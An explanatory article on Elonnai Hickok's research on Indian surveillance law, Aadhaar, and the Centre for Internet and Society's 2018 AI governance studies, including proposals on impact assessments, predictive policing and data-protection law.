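# Elonnai Hickok on AI governance and human rights in India

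## Who is Elonnai Hickok, and how did her work on privacy and Aadhaar lead to AI?

Elonnai Hickok is a digital-rights researcher who has written on privacy, state surveillance and artificial intelligence, mostly as they concern India. She is managing director of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a forum where companies, civil-society groups, academics and investors address government demands on technology companies that affect free expression and privacy. Earlier she was chief operating officer of the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian non-profit that researches internet policy. In 2018, she and her colleagues there published some of the early studies of how India was using AI, after several years of work on interception, DNA databases and Aadhaar, India's national identity system.

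Hickok studied international development and political science at the University of Toronto. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), in its *Interview with GNI Managing Director Elonnai Hickok* (2025), credited her with 15 years in the field, which puts her start at about 2010. By 2018 she was leading CIS's work on privacy, surveillance and cybersecurity, according to her speaker profile for the Privacy Conference 2018, and had also written on DNA profiling and on when companies are liable for what their users post. She also co-chaired a working group on labour and the economy at the time for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with researchers and civil society. She was then a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, whose profile, *Elonnai Hickok*, lists two papers from 2021, both on influence operations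 (organised campaigns to sway opinion). She had already represented a member organisation at GNI and served as an alternate board member before she joined its staff in 2022. GNI's *Team* page now lists her as managing director.

Most of Hickok's AI papers have between two and nine authors, and a post under her account at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) may be by other people. For example, CIS lists a review called "AI in Governance", dated 17 April 2018, among her content, but Arindrajit Basu and Hickok credit it to S. Goudarzi and N. Khaniejo in *Artificial Intelligence in the Governance Sector in India*, a CIS report from later that year.

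### Surveillance law

Her early writing dealt with what the Indian state could demand from companies. In *Government Access to Private-Sector Data in India*, Abraham and Hickok (2012) found overlapping authorities and little transparency, and called for a single privacy law with independent oversight. In *A Comparison of Indian Legislation to Draft International Principles on Surveillance*, Hickok (2013) checked India's interception rules and telecom licences against each of 14 draft principles for surveillance that respects human rights.

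Indian law did contain some limits. Under the main interception rules, an order had to give reasons, and officials could issue one only if other reasonable means would not work. It lapsed after 60 days, or 180 with renewals. In a comparison published by the Centre for Internet and Society, Hickok found that the law mostly lacked protections that the person under surveillance could use. A senior home-ministry official, not a judge, approved the order, and nobody had to tell the target, even afterwards. Phone and internet companies faced penalties for unlawful interception, but government agencies did not, and individuals had no way to seek redress. A committee reviewed orders every two months but published no figures. The draft principles also called for the state to pay for its own surveillance, as a check on overuse. India's licences instead put much of the cost on the providers, who had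 to supply facilities including a free air-conditioned room for the monitoring staff.

The 2013 comparison looked only at texts, so it shows what officials were allowed to do, not how often they did it. Some of it is out of date because the Telecommunications Act replaced the 1885 Telegraph Act in December 2023, as Arun notes in *Communications Under Siege*. But it is directly linked to Hickok's AI work. She and Basu cited it in 2018 when they wrote that India needed stronger surveillance law, as police forces were starting to collect data for predictive software.

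### Aadhaar and the joining of databases

Aadhaar gives each enrolled resident a number tied to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. The Unique Identification Authority of India, a government body created in 2009, runs it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019) put the number of holders at 1.17 billion by February 2018. To prove their identity, people give a ration shop or bank their number and, say, a fingerprint. The shop or bank sends both to a central database, which returns a yes or a no.

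CIS studied the system in *Big Data in Governance in India*, a volume from about 2016 edited by Hickok, Chattapadhyay and Abraham. Amber Sinha, a CIS colleague, wrote the chapters on Aadhaar and policing. On the most important point, "seeding", he cited an earlier article by Hickok. Seeding means adding the Aadhaar number to the records that each department already keeps. Before seeding, a ration list and a school register might both include the same girl under two spellings of her name, with no reliable way to match them. Once both carry her number, a clerk or a program can join them in one step. Sinha reviewed the government's online services, from birth certificates to pensions, and concluded that a shared number could turn them into a "360 degree" profile of a citizen.

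He also described the benefits. The state can see whether someone is claiming the same subsidy in two districts, tax fraud is easier to spot, and a person who moves house could update one record instead of ten. The risks he described were profiling, the use of data for purposes nobody had agreed to, and errors. Poor cameras caused failures at enrolment and at the counter, and someone who fails a check can lose their food ration. He cited a published estimate that up to one in 121 people would have biometrics that matched somebody else's, which is about ten million in a population of 1.2 billion.

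Clerical mistakes can do the same damage. The People's Archive of Rural India reported in *What's in a name* that five pupils at a village school in Andhra Pradesh lost their scholarships because their Aadhaar cards misspelt their names. One was a ten-year-old called Indu, whose card read "Hindu". Her family applied for a correction, but the new card had the same mistake.

All this went ahead before India enacted a general data-protection law in 2023. Sinha complained that no rules specified how agencies could share the data they held, or who owned it afterwards.

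His chapter on policing is even closer to what people now call AI. Several states wanted to forecast crime using a national network linking about 14,000 police stations. Sinha accepted that an overworked force could use help deciding where to send officers. But Indian police keep "history sheets" on people they suspect, often without a conviction, and members of communities that colonial law had branded criminal are over-represented in them. Software that learns from those files will send more officers to the same people, which leads to more records on them. He also thought the plan odd because the states had not finished digitising the files.

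This volume was about big data, so calling Aadhaar a precedent for AI is an inference from it, though it seems a fair one. A predictive model needs many facts about the same person in one record, and a common identity number makes it possible to link them.

### Predicting school dropouts in Andhra Pradesh

In 2016, The Wire's *Aadhaar in Andhra* described how the government of Andhra Pradesh was already working with Microsoft to predict which pupils would drop out of school. Activists said that seven in ten girls dropped out before the tenth standard (the year of the first big public exam), and officials learned of dropouts three months late.

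The project drew on three sources:

- a national database of school buildings and teachers, down to the number of working toilets
- pupils' exam results and enrolment records
- socio-economic information from the Aadhaar system

Microsoft's software used patterns in past records to estimate each pupil's probability of dropping out. A local education officer could pick a school and see each pupil's score. The pilot covered a little over 1,000 schools and 50,000 pupils, and the state planned to reach more than five million.

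The third source, Aadhaar, is puzzling because enrolment, according to Sinha, collected names, dates of birth, addresses and biometrics, but not income. An unnamed source told The Wire that the state could use the Aadhaar number to check whether a pupil's parents were on the rural job-guarantee scheme, but The Wire could not confirm this. If that is right, Aadhaar was more useful for linking records than for the data it held. It was also the obvious way to follow a child from one year to the next. During the pilot, officials had to match tenth-standard results with eleventh-standard enrolment to find out who had left, and a common number would spare them that work.

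Anil Bhansali of Microsoft put the system's "prediction rate" at over 90%. The company had not yet checked its forecasts against the following year's dropouts, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many pupils drop out. If one in ten does, a program that flags nobody is right 90% of the time. The pilot also included no help for the pupils it flagged, so it could not show that prediction keeps children in school. On privacy, Bhansali said that the data stayed in India, that the state owned it, and that Microsoft used no personally identifiable information unless the client asked. That last assurance offers little protection here, because an officer has to know who a child is to counsel her. He also said that the same data could show which teachers were more efficient, which is the drift from one purpose to another that Sinha had in mind.

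Anita Kumar of Plan India, a charity that works on girls' education, thought the project could help, but said that dropouts would continue as long as teachers beat their pupils. The state continued the project, and Yo! Vizag reported in *Microsoft helps AP Govt to reduce dropout rate in Visakhapatnam schools* a forecast of about 19,500 dropouts in Visakhapatnam district for 2018–19. Sinha cited the use of Aadhaar data in the state's schools as a case with no regulatory oversight. Basu and Hickok later listed the project among India's uses of AI in education.

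### DNA profiling and the Puttaswamy judgment

In July 2017 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, published a draft bill to create national and regional DNA databanks. CIS had sat on a government committee that considered an earlier version and dissented from the committee's conclusions. Hickok (2017) went through the new text clause by clause in *High Level Comparison and Analysis of the Use and Regulation of DNA*.

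She found that the new draft improved on the 2015 version, which had also allowed a bank of population statistics, by limiting the databank to identifying people and setting rules for destroying samples. But people whose DNA was on file would have no right to be told when someone used it, to see the record or to challenge its storage, and the bank's director could apparently decide alone who got access. In her post for the Centre for Internet and Society, she also asked for a study of false matches, given India's population and its many large families of close relatives. The bill never became law. Ministers reintroduced a lapsed successor in July 2019, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The DNA Technology (Use and Application) Regulation Bill, 2019*, and the government withdrew it in 2023.

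Three days after the CIS post, Hickok wrote *Here's why we need a lot more discussion* (2017) for the Hindustan Times. She was worried that the Law Commission's report had called it "a matter of academic debate" whether the Constitution protected privacy, and she asked for a comprehensive privacy law. Seventeen days later, on 24 August 2017, the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does protect privacy.

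The case was *Puttaswamy v Union of India*, and it grew out of a retired judge's challenge to Aadhaar. The government had argued that Indians had no constitutional right to privacy, relying on decisions from the 1950s and 1960s. Nine judges unanimously disagreed. They held that privacy is one of the fundamental rights, which are the rights in Part III of the Constitution that bind the state. They include equality (Article 14), free speech (Article 19) and life and personal liberty (Article 21). The state may still intrude on privacy, but it has to pass a proportionality test, which Basu and Hickok set out for AI in government roughly as follows:

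1. A law must already exist that permits the intrusion.
2. The intrusion must be necessary for a legitimate aim of the state.
3. The means must be proportionate, with a rational connection to that aim.

The dropout project predates the judgment, but it is still useful to apply the test to it. Keeping children in school is plainly a legitimate aim, and exam marks are rationally connected to it. The test's first step is harder to meet, because the state would have to point to a law that lets it pool these records and score each child. This application of the test is an inference and does not come from Basu and Hickok.

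### The case for Aadhaar and the 2018 ruling

The government justified Aadhaar as a way to help the poor as much as to improve efficiency. People without identity papers struggle to claim what the state owes them, and middlemen can collect subsidies in the names of people who do not exist. Arora (2019), in *Benign dataveillance*, pointed to news coverage, including the BBC's, that welcomed Aadhaar for giving the poor an identity that anyone could verify anywhere.

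In September 2018 the Supreme Court largely accepted this. By four votes to one, the judges upheld Aadhaar and let the state require it for welfare benefits. The majority used a stricter form of the proportionality test, which also requires that no less intrusive method would work as well and that the gain outweighs the harm to the right. They reasoned that the system collected little data and that food and income support are matters of dignity too. But they struck down the part of Section 57 of the Aadhaar Act that let private companies demand the number, a section Sinha had singled out in the CIS volume. They also ruled that schools could not require Aadhaar for admission and that no child should lose a benefit for lacking a number. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, dissenting, would have struck down the whole Act. In 2019 Parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again, with the customer's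 consent.

The ruling went against CIS's position on profiling. The majority did not think that Aadhaar would create a surveillance state, partly because different agencies kept their data in separate silos. Sinha had argued that seeding makes the silos easy to join, and Andhra Pradesh had been joining them since 2016. The disagreement is largely about whether to judge the risk by the central database or by the departments that share its number.

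Basu and Hickok's criticism of AI policy is part of the same disagreement. In 2018, the commerce ministry's AI Task Force and the government policy think tank NITI Aayog each published a paper on AI. The Task Force expected the Aadhaar Act, the privacy judgment and the work on a data-protection bill to protect consumers' data. According to Basu and Hickok, neither paper addressed the implications of Aadhaar as a whole, or the danger of rolling out AI before a data-protection law was in place. That objection holds even if Aadhaar is lawful. India's closest equivalent to such a law in 2018 was Section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which did not cover government bodies.

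## What did the 2018 studies find about AI in India, and what limits did they propose for government use?

In 2018, the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) published four reports, all co-written by Hickok, on how Indian hospitals, banks, manufacturers and government bodies were using AI. *Artificial Intelligence in India*, the CIS page that collects them, lists the same questions for every sector: what people use AI for, who develops and regulates it, what effects it has or could have, and what makes it hard to regulate. Google India paid for the research, and Google's own products appear in the reports, including eye-screening software and a payments app. CIS labelled all the reports drafts.

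### Health, finance and manufacturing

*Artificial Intelligence in the Healthcare Industry in India*, by Paul, Hickok and colleagues, identified 14 hospitals that were using AI, mostly for diagnosis and for monitoring patients. Start-ups struggled to find usable Indian medical records, so they often trained their software on American and European data, which can represent Indian patients poorly. No regulator was responsible for medical AI. Hospitals asked for clinical trials, but developers complained that a product could be obsolete by the time it was approved. The authors wanted a national regulator and a certification system designed for software. They also thought that AI was reducing inequality in healthcare, but they based this on the projects' aims, not on results for patients.

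Chatbots were the most visible use of AI in banking, though they had trouble with Indian languages because there was little text in those languages to train on. Goudarzi, Hickok and Sinha, in *AI in Banking and Finance*, thought that credit scoring and fraud detection probably mattered more, though there was less public information about them. Lenders were scoring applicants on their spending, family history and mobile-phone data. Hickok and her co-authors warned that Indian banks were already biased in deciding who got loans, and that software trained on those decisions would learn the same bias. India had no anti-discrimination rules for credit scoring, but some banks insisted on examining a start-up's algorithm before using it, mainly to protect themselves.

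Basu and Hickok cited the report on manufacturing and services, by Jujjavarapu, Hickok and Sinha, for examples of the government working with companies on agriculture. They also explained that manufacturers and government ministries may need different rules because fundamental rights bind the government, but Indian courts had not settled how far they bind private companies. A manufacturer using AI may therefore have fewer obligations to people than a police force does.

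### What the governance report found

Basu and Hickok defined AI as a learning system that can make decisions, and automation as the repetition of a task or a routine decision. They wrote that AI "replaces the brain whereas automation replaces the muscles". The definition of AI is hard to apply, and they did not always follow it. Their survey includes Daksh, a bomb-disposal robot that soldiers steer by remote control. The definition also excludes some software that can do serious harm, such as a fixed rule that stops someone's food ration when a fingerprint check fails.

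They looked at five areas of government:

- In policing, Punjab had an app that let an officer photograph a suspect and get back a criminal record within minutes.
- In education, the main government project was Andhra Pradesh's attempt to predict school dropouts.
- In defence, a company called Innefu Labs was tracking social media posts to help two central forces predict where protests would take place.
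- In government services, Microsoft and an agricultural research institute were texting farmers the best date to sow.
- In the courts, they found no sign that India planned to use AI to decide cases, so they relied on American examples.

Most uses of AI were still "on the horizon". Private firms were building most of the technology. Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka were ahead of other states. Police and teachers often lacked training even in ordinary computing. The armed forces did not fully trust the systems the government's own laboratory was building for them.

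The authors counted 25 government initiatives and 15 users of AI, but these figures are only a rough guide. The initiatives include policy papers as well as working systems, and the breakdown into six state and twenty national projects adds up to 26, not 25. They gave the number of developers as 38 in one sentence and 35 in the next, and their figures for the five areas add up to 33. Every page is marked "working draft". The survey of uses relied on press releases, media briefings and newspaper articles, so it is better evidence of what officials and companies had announced than of what worked.

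### Who is responsible, and under what rules?

Basu and Hickok argued that the government must respect fundamental rights whenever it helps to develop or use a system, even if a private firm wrote the software and owns the code. In their view, the government cannot escape responsibility for harm by blaming the firm.

Basu and Hickok cited *Pradeep Kumar Biswas*, a 2002 Supreme Court case on bodies under the government's financial, functional or administrative control. It concerned whether a public research institute counted as part of the state, so it does not settle what duties a software company has. But the argument about the government's own duty does not depend on the case, because the police are still part of the state when they act on a forecast. For the companies, Basu and Hickok proposed standard contracts that would require transparency, compliance with the Constitution and continuous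 evaluation by experts.

They wanted to judge government AI by tests that Indian courts already used. Besides the proportionality test for privacy, they set out three:

- Under Article 21, a procedure that takes away life or personal liberty must be "fair, just and reasonable". This comes from *Maneka Gandhi* (1978), a case about a passport that the government had impounded without giving reasons.
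- Under Article 14, if the state sorts people into groups, there must be a clear difference between those inside and outside a group, and that difference must have a rational connection to the state's aim.
- Under Article 19, a restriction on speech must be reasonable. It has to be closely related to its purpose, and it cannot be arbitrary or excessive.

The third test matters most for software like Innefu's, because people may post less if they know the police use their posts to predict protests.

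Basu and Hickok were also worried about indirect discrimination, where a rule looks neutral but falls disproportionately on a protected group. The Delhi High Court had recognised the idea in January 2018, in *Madhu v Northern Railway*. Software can easily discriminate in this way without anyone intending it, and the authors described three stages at which bias can enter:

1. The training data may be incomplete or wrong. India's crime statistics, for example, record only the main offence in each police report, so a rape and murder count as one crime.
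2. The developer has to turn a vague question, such as how dangerous someone is, into a number, and loses information in doing so.
3. The person using the result may misread it. A teacher might treat a low score as a fact about a child without knowing how the software produced it.

### The checks they borrowed

The most detailed checklist in the report is ALGO-CARE, which Marion Oswald and others had developed in a study of a British police tool for predicting reoffending. It has eight criteria:

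- Advisory: the software does not replace human judgement.
- Lawful: its purpose, its effects and its use of data are necessary and proportionate.
- Granularity: users consider what the data mean, what is missing and how different sources fit together.
- Ownership: intellectual property does not prevent an outside expert from examining the system for a court case.
- Challengeable: people can contest the results.
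- Accuracy: the design includes checks on whether the results are right.
- Responsible: its use respects human rights and wider ethical principles.
- Explainable: people can understand how it reached a result.

For the last criterion, Basu and Hickok wanted developers to be able to say which facts most influenced a decision and which would have changed it. This does not require publishing every line of code.

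They proposed that a department carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of a system's likely effects on people, before putting the system into use. They took their version from the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York. The department would assess its own system, let outside researchers review it, publish notice of both reviews, ask for public comments, and pay special attention to vulnerable groups who might not be able to take part. The authors thought a proper assessment should include all five elements; self-assessment alone would let the department that wants the system decide whether it is safe.

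They also suggested a standing committee to keep evaluating the AI that government bodies use, and said that no country had such a body. They left open who would sit on it, when it would step in, what companies would have to show it, how much it would publish and whether it could enforce its findings.

Finally, they proposed three factors for deciding how much to leave to a machine. A system needs more human control if it tries to predict human behaviour, if a mistake could do serious harm, or if its users are state agents such as the police. Weather alerts for farmers score low on all three, so most of that work can be automated. For predictive policing and autonomous weapons, they wanted a person to monitor the system continuously and make the final decision.

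### Testing the rules on Delhi's crime map

Delhi's police had already begun using CMAPS (Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System), which they had developed with India's space agency. It combined calls to the police helpline with satellite images and used a clustering algorithm to mark "hot spots", areas where crimes were close together. At the time of the report, the police updated the map every 15 days and used it to decide where to send officers. They could also look up people who had been near a crime, including victims and witnesses.

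Basu and Hickok described the system but did not apply their tests to it one by one. The analysis below is an attempt to do so.

The privacy test first requires a law that permits the data collection, and they did not name one for CMAPS. The fair-procedure test is easier to meet while the map only guides patrols. It becomes harder to meet if officers start to stop or arrest people for being in a hot spot, because the map does not show what any one person has done. Under ALGO-CARE, CMAPS is advisory because senior officers review the reports and decide what to do. It is harder to challenge, because people who live in a hot spot may not know it and so have no reason to object.

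Under the classification test, the difference between a hot spot and any other area must have a rational connection to preventing crime. It does if the records show where crime happens, but they may partly reflect where the police have looked for it.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a month, but the police patrol the first twice as heavily and so record 30 offences there and 15 in the second. The first now appears to have twice as much crime. If the police keep dividing their patrols the same way, they will record 30 and 15 again next month, and they won't be able to detect the mistake from the data. If they instead respond to the map by sending 80% of patrols to the first neighbourhood, and recorded crime rises and falls in line with patrols, they will record 36 offences there and 9 in the second. The recorded gap is then four to one, although both neighbourhoods still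 have 100 offences.

This can also make the software look successful, because police will usually find more crime wherever they send more officers. Basu and Hickok pointed out that supporters of PredPol, an American crime-prediction program, often cited the extra crimes that police found in the areas it marked as high risk.

The example probably overstates the problem for Delhi, because residents can call the helpline whether or not there is a patrol nearby. The problem also matters less for crimes such as murder, which people usually report, than for minor drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves. Still, *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation, reports evidence of bias in the real system. It cites an ethnographic study from 2017 to 2019, which found that the data going into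 CMAPS reflected biases of caste, religion, gender and class, and that areas where vulnerable groups lived were over-policed as a result. An ethnography can show how this happens, but it does not measure the size of the effect.

Having a person make the final decision does not solve this, since Delhi's senior officers see the same skewed records that the software uses. An impact assessment is more likely to work because outside researchers could compare the map with other evidence, such as a survey asking households about crimes they never reported.

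### Would the proposals work?

Basu and Hickok also borrowed "experimental proportionality" from Oswald and others. Nobody knows a system's full effects before using it, so a court would first let a public body run a trial if the body could show a legitimate aim and a plausible theory of how the software would help. The court would hold a second hearing within a fixed time, once there was evidence of the effects.

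The argument for this is that demanding proof in advance would block useful systems along with harmful ones, and a fixed second hearing gives the public body a reason to collect evidence. But the public body gets the benefit of the doubt at the start, while the people it is policing bear the risk. The evidence at the second hearing may also be misleading. In the invented example, the police could show the judge that recorded crime in the hot spot had risen from 30 to 36, as the software seemed to predict. Indian courts are also slow, and Basu and Hickok themselves warned that a system might change before a court ruled on it. They suggested quicker ways to settle disputes outside court.

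One reason to use AI in government is to reduce delay, and the authors acknowledged that too much review by the standing committee could bring back the bureaucracy that AI was supposed to remove. Their three factors suggest a solution, though they did not apply them to this problem. The committee could examine every policing system before use and only spot-check systems such as those for weather alerts.

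They also suggested that it might be prudent for the government to fund lower-risk uses of AI, in education, agriculture, healthcare and service delivery, before predictive policing and defence.

### Police use of AI since 2018

Basu and Hickok repeated a newspaper forecast that predictive policing would reach five states by March 2018 and every state by the end of that year. The forecast was far too optimistic. In their 2026 report, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation described Andhra Pradesh's "AI4AP Police" as a recent pilot in three districts. In Odisha, one of the five states in the forecast, police in the city of Rourkela had only recently announced a program to predict suspects from a database of habitual offenders. The two groups gave examples rather than a count for every state, but such recent launches are hard to reconcile with national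 coverage in 2018. Delhi had by then been using CMAPS for almost a decade.

Facial recognition has become much more prominent since 2018, when Basu and Hickok cited Punjab's app, a pilot in Rajasthan and a few plans for analysing CCTV footage. By 2026, Hyderabad and Bengaluru had large camera networks with facial recognition, and Delhi's police had announced a plan for 10,000 AI-enabled cameras. Lucknow had installed more than a thousand cameras meant to alert police when someone makes a gesture of distress. The purpose of these systems can also change. Delhi's police originally bought facial recognition to help find missing children, but an *Indian Express* investigation revealed that they also used it during the 2019 protests against a new citizenship law.

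Both groups campaign on these issues and strongly criticize the government. Like the 2018 report, they offer more evidence of what police forces have announced or bought than of how well the systems work.

In one of their examples, Maharashtra's chief minister announced a tool that would analyse people's speech to help police identify suspected illegal immigrants from Bangladesh. He said it was 60% accurate and would reach 100% within months. Linguists doubt that this is possible, because people on both sides of the border speak overlapping dialects of Bengali. This overlap is a problem under the classification test as well as for accuracy, since speech is a poor guide to nationality. A false match could also be very serious for an Indian citizen. The two groups report that India has deported thousands of Bengali-speaking Muslim citizens to Bangladesh without due process.

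The committee that Basu and Hickok proposed could have examined a tool like this before police used it. According to the two groups, India had no independent body as of February 2026 to check whether predictive policing systems were effective or fair.

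## What did Hickok and her co-authors ask of India's AI strategy and data-protection law?

In June 2018, Hickok and her colleagues at CIS responded to the two AI plans the Indian government published that year. They supported public spending on AI but thought the government had paid too little attention to the people the software would be used to judge. By September they had also written their own policy agenda and commented on the Srikrishna bill, a draft data-protection law.

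### What the government wanted

The commerce ministry's AI Task Force reported in March 2018. Its members wanted India to treat AI as a "scalable problem solver" and not only a source of growth, according to a summary in Digital Watch's *India*. Their main proposal was a National Artificial Intelligence Mission to coordinate projects, fund research centres, and connect universities, companies and ministries. The mission would cost 12 billion rupees over five years (The Hans India, 2018). V. Kamakoti, who chaired the Task Force, expected AI to make farming more productive without taking away jobs.

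NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper from June 2018, focused on healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. NITI Aayog chose these sectors because AI could greatly benefit the public there, but companies would not invest enough on their own. India had fewer than 500 expert cancer pathologists, for example, and more than a million new cancer cases a year. Software could help an ordinary pathologist make a good diagnosis. The paper also cited an estimate that AI could raise India's annual growth by 1.3 percentage points by 2035. The estimate came from Accenture, a consultancy that had helped produce the strategy.

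NITI Aayog wanted a data-protection law that would protect rights "without stifling innovation". It also proposed sector guidelines, written with industry, and self-regulation by companies.

### What CIS liked and what it found missing

Hickok, Mohandas and Barooah (2018), in *The AI Task Force Report*, welcomed the national mission because government projects had been fragmented and public money would encourage research. They also liked the Task Force's interest in technology for disabled people. Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018), in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, thought NITI Aayog had covered ethics in more detail than the Task Force, but criticised NITI Aayog for leaving out disability, manufacturing and defence.

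Both replies criticised the government for releasing its plans quietly and without asking for public comments. Neither plan discussed whether people should be able to get an explanation of an automated decision or opt out of one.

The Task Force had also suggested a pilot centre to build an "autonomous AI machine" that would combine many streams of data and give the public predictions "across all domains". Hickok and her colleagues wanted the government to first settle questions such as who would be liable for the machine's mistakes and how people could seek redress. They suggested involving a person in its decisions or including a way to switch it off.

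Abraham and colleagues wanted the public to be able to audit AI used by the government, especially if it affected fundamental rights. NITI Aayog preferred to give explanations rather than publish code, because few clients would understand the code and people who knew what a system measured might change their behaviour to game it.

That worry is reasonable for software that detects tax fraud, for example. But an explanation given to one person cannot show whether a system treats a whole group worse. An auditor could find that out by comparing many decisions. Abraham and colleagues asked for public access only "to an acceptable extent", which leaves room to keep some details secret, but they did not say where the limit should be.

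NITI Aayog thought India's patent law was too strict for AI and wanted a task force to suggest changes. Section 3(k) of the Patents Act bars patents on algorithms. Abraham and colleagues saw no historical evidence that companies needed patents to develop AI, and warned that widespread patenting could stop smaller firms from using AI. They preferred arrangements such as compensatory liability, under which others can generally use an invention if they pay for it.

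Both government plans included a marketplace where companies could buy and sell data. NITI Aayog's version would also offer trained models and data-labelling services. NITI Aayog expected private firms to run such marketplaces under government rules on consent and anonymisation, and hoped they would make data cheaper and easier for start-ups to find.

Hickok and colleagues worried that privacy could become a right only for people who could afford it. They did not explain how, but it could happen if people were offered money or a discount for their data, since those who most needed the money would find it hardest to refuse. Even so, in *AI in India*, CIS's policy agenda that September, Sinha, Hickok and Basu thought a government data marketplace could help firms that lacked data. They wanted to limit it to private-sector data so that it would not replace free access to government data.

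### India as a "garage"

NITI Aayog hoped that India would become an AI "garage" for developing countries. Companies would develop products in India, such as a tool for diagnosing tuberculosis, and then adapt them for places with similar problems, such as South East Asia or Africa. "Solve for India means solve for 40% or more of the world," NITI Aayog wrote. It also called India a "playground" for companies and an ideal "test-bed".

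Abraham and colleagues objected that, without a comprehensive privacy law or settled rules for AI, Indians could become "test subjects" for technologies with unknown effects.

Sinha and colleagues were more positive about the garage, which they thought could give India a leading role in deciding how countries use AI. They suggested that every project should clearly benefit India. This would rule out using Indians to test a product meant only for other countries, but it would not protect the individuals in a trial. A tuberculosis tool could benefit India and still miss the disease in some of the patients it was tested on. Those patients would also need to know about the trial and have a doctor check the results.

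The Centre for Internet and Society raised the garage problem again in its 2020 comments on a NITI Aayog draft, but Hickok is not listed as an author.

### A policy agenda of their own

Much of the September agenda is about building more AI. Sinha and colleagues wanted the government to fund research and publish more of its own data for start-ups to use. They also suggested ways for researchers to use companies' data without receiving a copy. Under the agenda, medical schools would teach AI, engineering courses would include ethics and privacy, and training would reach rural communities, disabled people and women. They wanted India to have more data storage capacity but opposed a general rule that data must stay in the country.

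Their legal plan had five main parts:

- **Privacy:** a general law would cover both companies and the government. It would also deal with automated decisions and the use of public data to train AI.
- **Discrimination:** new rules would cover indirect discrimination, such as a lender using an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for caste or religion.
- **Competition:** regulators would look at whether a company's data gave it market power. The authors were cautious about this, because rivals can often find or collect similar data.
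- **Consumer protection:** the law would treat using people's data against their interests as an unfair trade practice, which would give them a fairly quick way to complain.
- **Existing rules:** each sector would check whether its current rules already covered AI, then consider amending them before writing new ones.

The last part, a review by sector, is a compromise between regulating everything at once and leaving companies alone. For example, India already had rules for medical devices and automated investment advice, and Abraham and colleagues pointed out that amending rules often takes less time than creating them. But a review by sector can miss software that belongs to no single sector, so the plan also depends on the general laws on privacy and discrimination.

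The agenda also repeated several proposals from the governance report, including impact assessments and a standing committee to review algorithms.

### The Srikrishna bill and a refused loan

An expert committee under Justice B. N. Srikrishna submitted its draft data-protection law to the government on 27 July 2018, along with its report, *A Free and Fair Digital Economy* (2018). In *The Srikrishna Committee Data Protection Bill and Artificial Intelligence in India*, Sinha and Hickok (2018) compared the bill with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had taken effect that May.

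Hickok and her co-authors found quite a lot to like in the data-protection bill. Its definition of harm included discrimination and the denial of a service because of an evaluation. Companies would have to practise "privacy by design", considering people's interests from the start. They would also have to assess the risks before using new technologies or profiling people on a large scale. A new data-protection authority could stop processing that was likely to cause harm.

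But according to their analysis for the Centre for Internet and Society, the bill, unlike the GDPR, did not require companies to explain the logic of an automated decision and did not let people opt out of one. The committee had left these protections out deliberately because it thought that making companies remove discrimination from their systems would work better, and that people could go to court if that failed.

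Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and a lender's software turns her down because few people in her neighbourhood have repaid theirs.

Under the GDPR, the lender would have to tell her that it had automated the decision and give her meaningful information about the logic. She might then learn that her neighbourhood had counted against her. She could also object to leaving the decision entirely to software. There are exceptions, including for decisions necessary for a contract, but a lender relying on that one would still have to let her ask for a person to review the decision.

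Under the Srikrishna bill, the lender would probably have had to assess the risk of discrimination before using the software. She could have asked what data it held about her and corrected mistakes such as a wrong address. But if the address was right, she might never have learned that it was the reason for the refusal, and she could have sued for discrimination only if she suspected it.

The committee had a point, since an assessment that leads the lender to stop using neighbourhoods helps every applicant, while an explanation mainly helps those who can challenge the decision. But a law can include both, as the GDPR does.

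The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 would leave her in much the same position as the Srikrishna bill. The lender must ensure that data it is likely to use for a decision about her is accurate and complete, and she can ask for a summary of it. But the Act gives people no rights over automated decisions, as Vipra (2025) notes in *Towards AI sovereignty*. Banking rules may separately require a lender to give a reason for refusing a loan.

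The Act requires impact assessments and audits only from companies that the government designates as "significant". Under rules published in November 2025, these companies must also check that their algorithms are unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The rules gave companies 18 months to prepare, so most duties are not due to begin until May 2027.

### When the government uses the data

The Srikrishna bill let the state process personal data without consent if this was necessary for certain functions, such as providing a benefit or issuing a licence. In *The Centre for Internet and Society’s comments and recommendations*, Sinha, Hickok and colleagues (2018) wanted the law to say "necessary and proportionate" rather than just "necessary".

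The extra word could make a big difference if, for example, a welfare office showed that it needed face scans to catch the last few people claiming a benefit twice. Under a proportionality test, the office would also have to show that catching them justified scanning everyone else. The committee accepted this principle in its own report, but the relevant section of the bill did not include it.

The bill had separate exemptions for national security and policing. It required processing for these purposes to be proportionate, which Sinha and colleagues welcomed, but freed the agencies from most other duties. The authors wanted an independent commission to examine requests to use the exemptions. They also wanted agencies to report data breaches, undergo audits, delete data after a set period, and tell people about the processing once it was safe to do so.

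The government moved in the opposite direction. After it introduced a revised bill in 2019, Justice Srikrishna himself objected to giving the state unfettered access to data in the name of security and sovereignty, The Quint reported in *Personal Data Protection Bill a Blank Signed Cheque to Government*. The 2023 Act lets the central government exempt whole agencies on grounds such as security and public order, and the exemption itself has no proportionality test. The constitutional test from the Puttaswamy judgment still applies, but a person would usually have to go to court to use it.

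### Which demands has India met?

India has done the most on funding. The IndiaAI mission, which the government launched in March 2024, supports computing power, data, skills and start-ups. Vipra puts the mission's subsidy for AI chips alone at about 50 billion rupees, roughly four times the total the Task Force had proposed for its own mission. The legal demands have had more mixed results.

| What CIS authors wanted | What India has done | Result |
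|---|---|---|
| Public funding and skills | Launched the IndiaAI mission | Met |
| Open government data | Runs a public data platform; the IndiaAI mission also supports access to data | Partly met |
| A privacy law for companies and government | Passed the 2023 Act, with broad exemptions for the state | Partly met |
| Explanations of automated decisions and a right to opt out | Included neither in the Act | Not met |
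| Impact assessments for AI | Requires data-protection assessments from "significant" companies | Partly met |
| Public audits of government AI | Has no general requirement | Not met |
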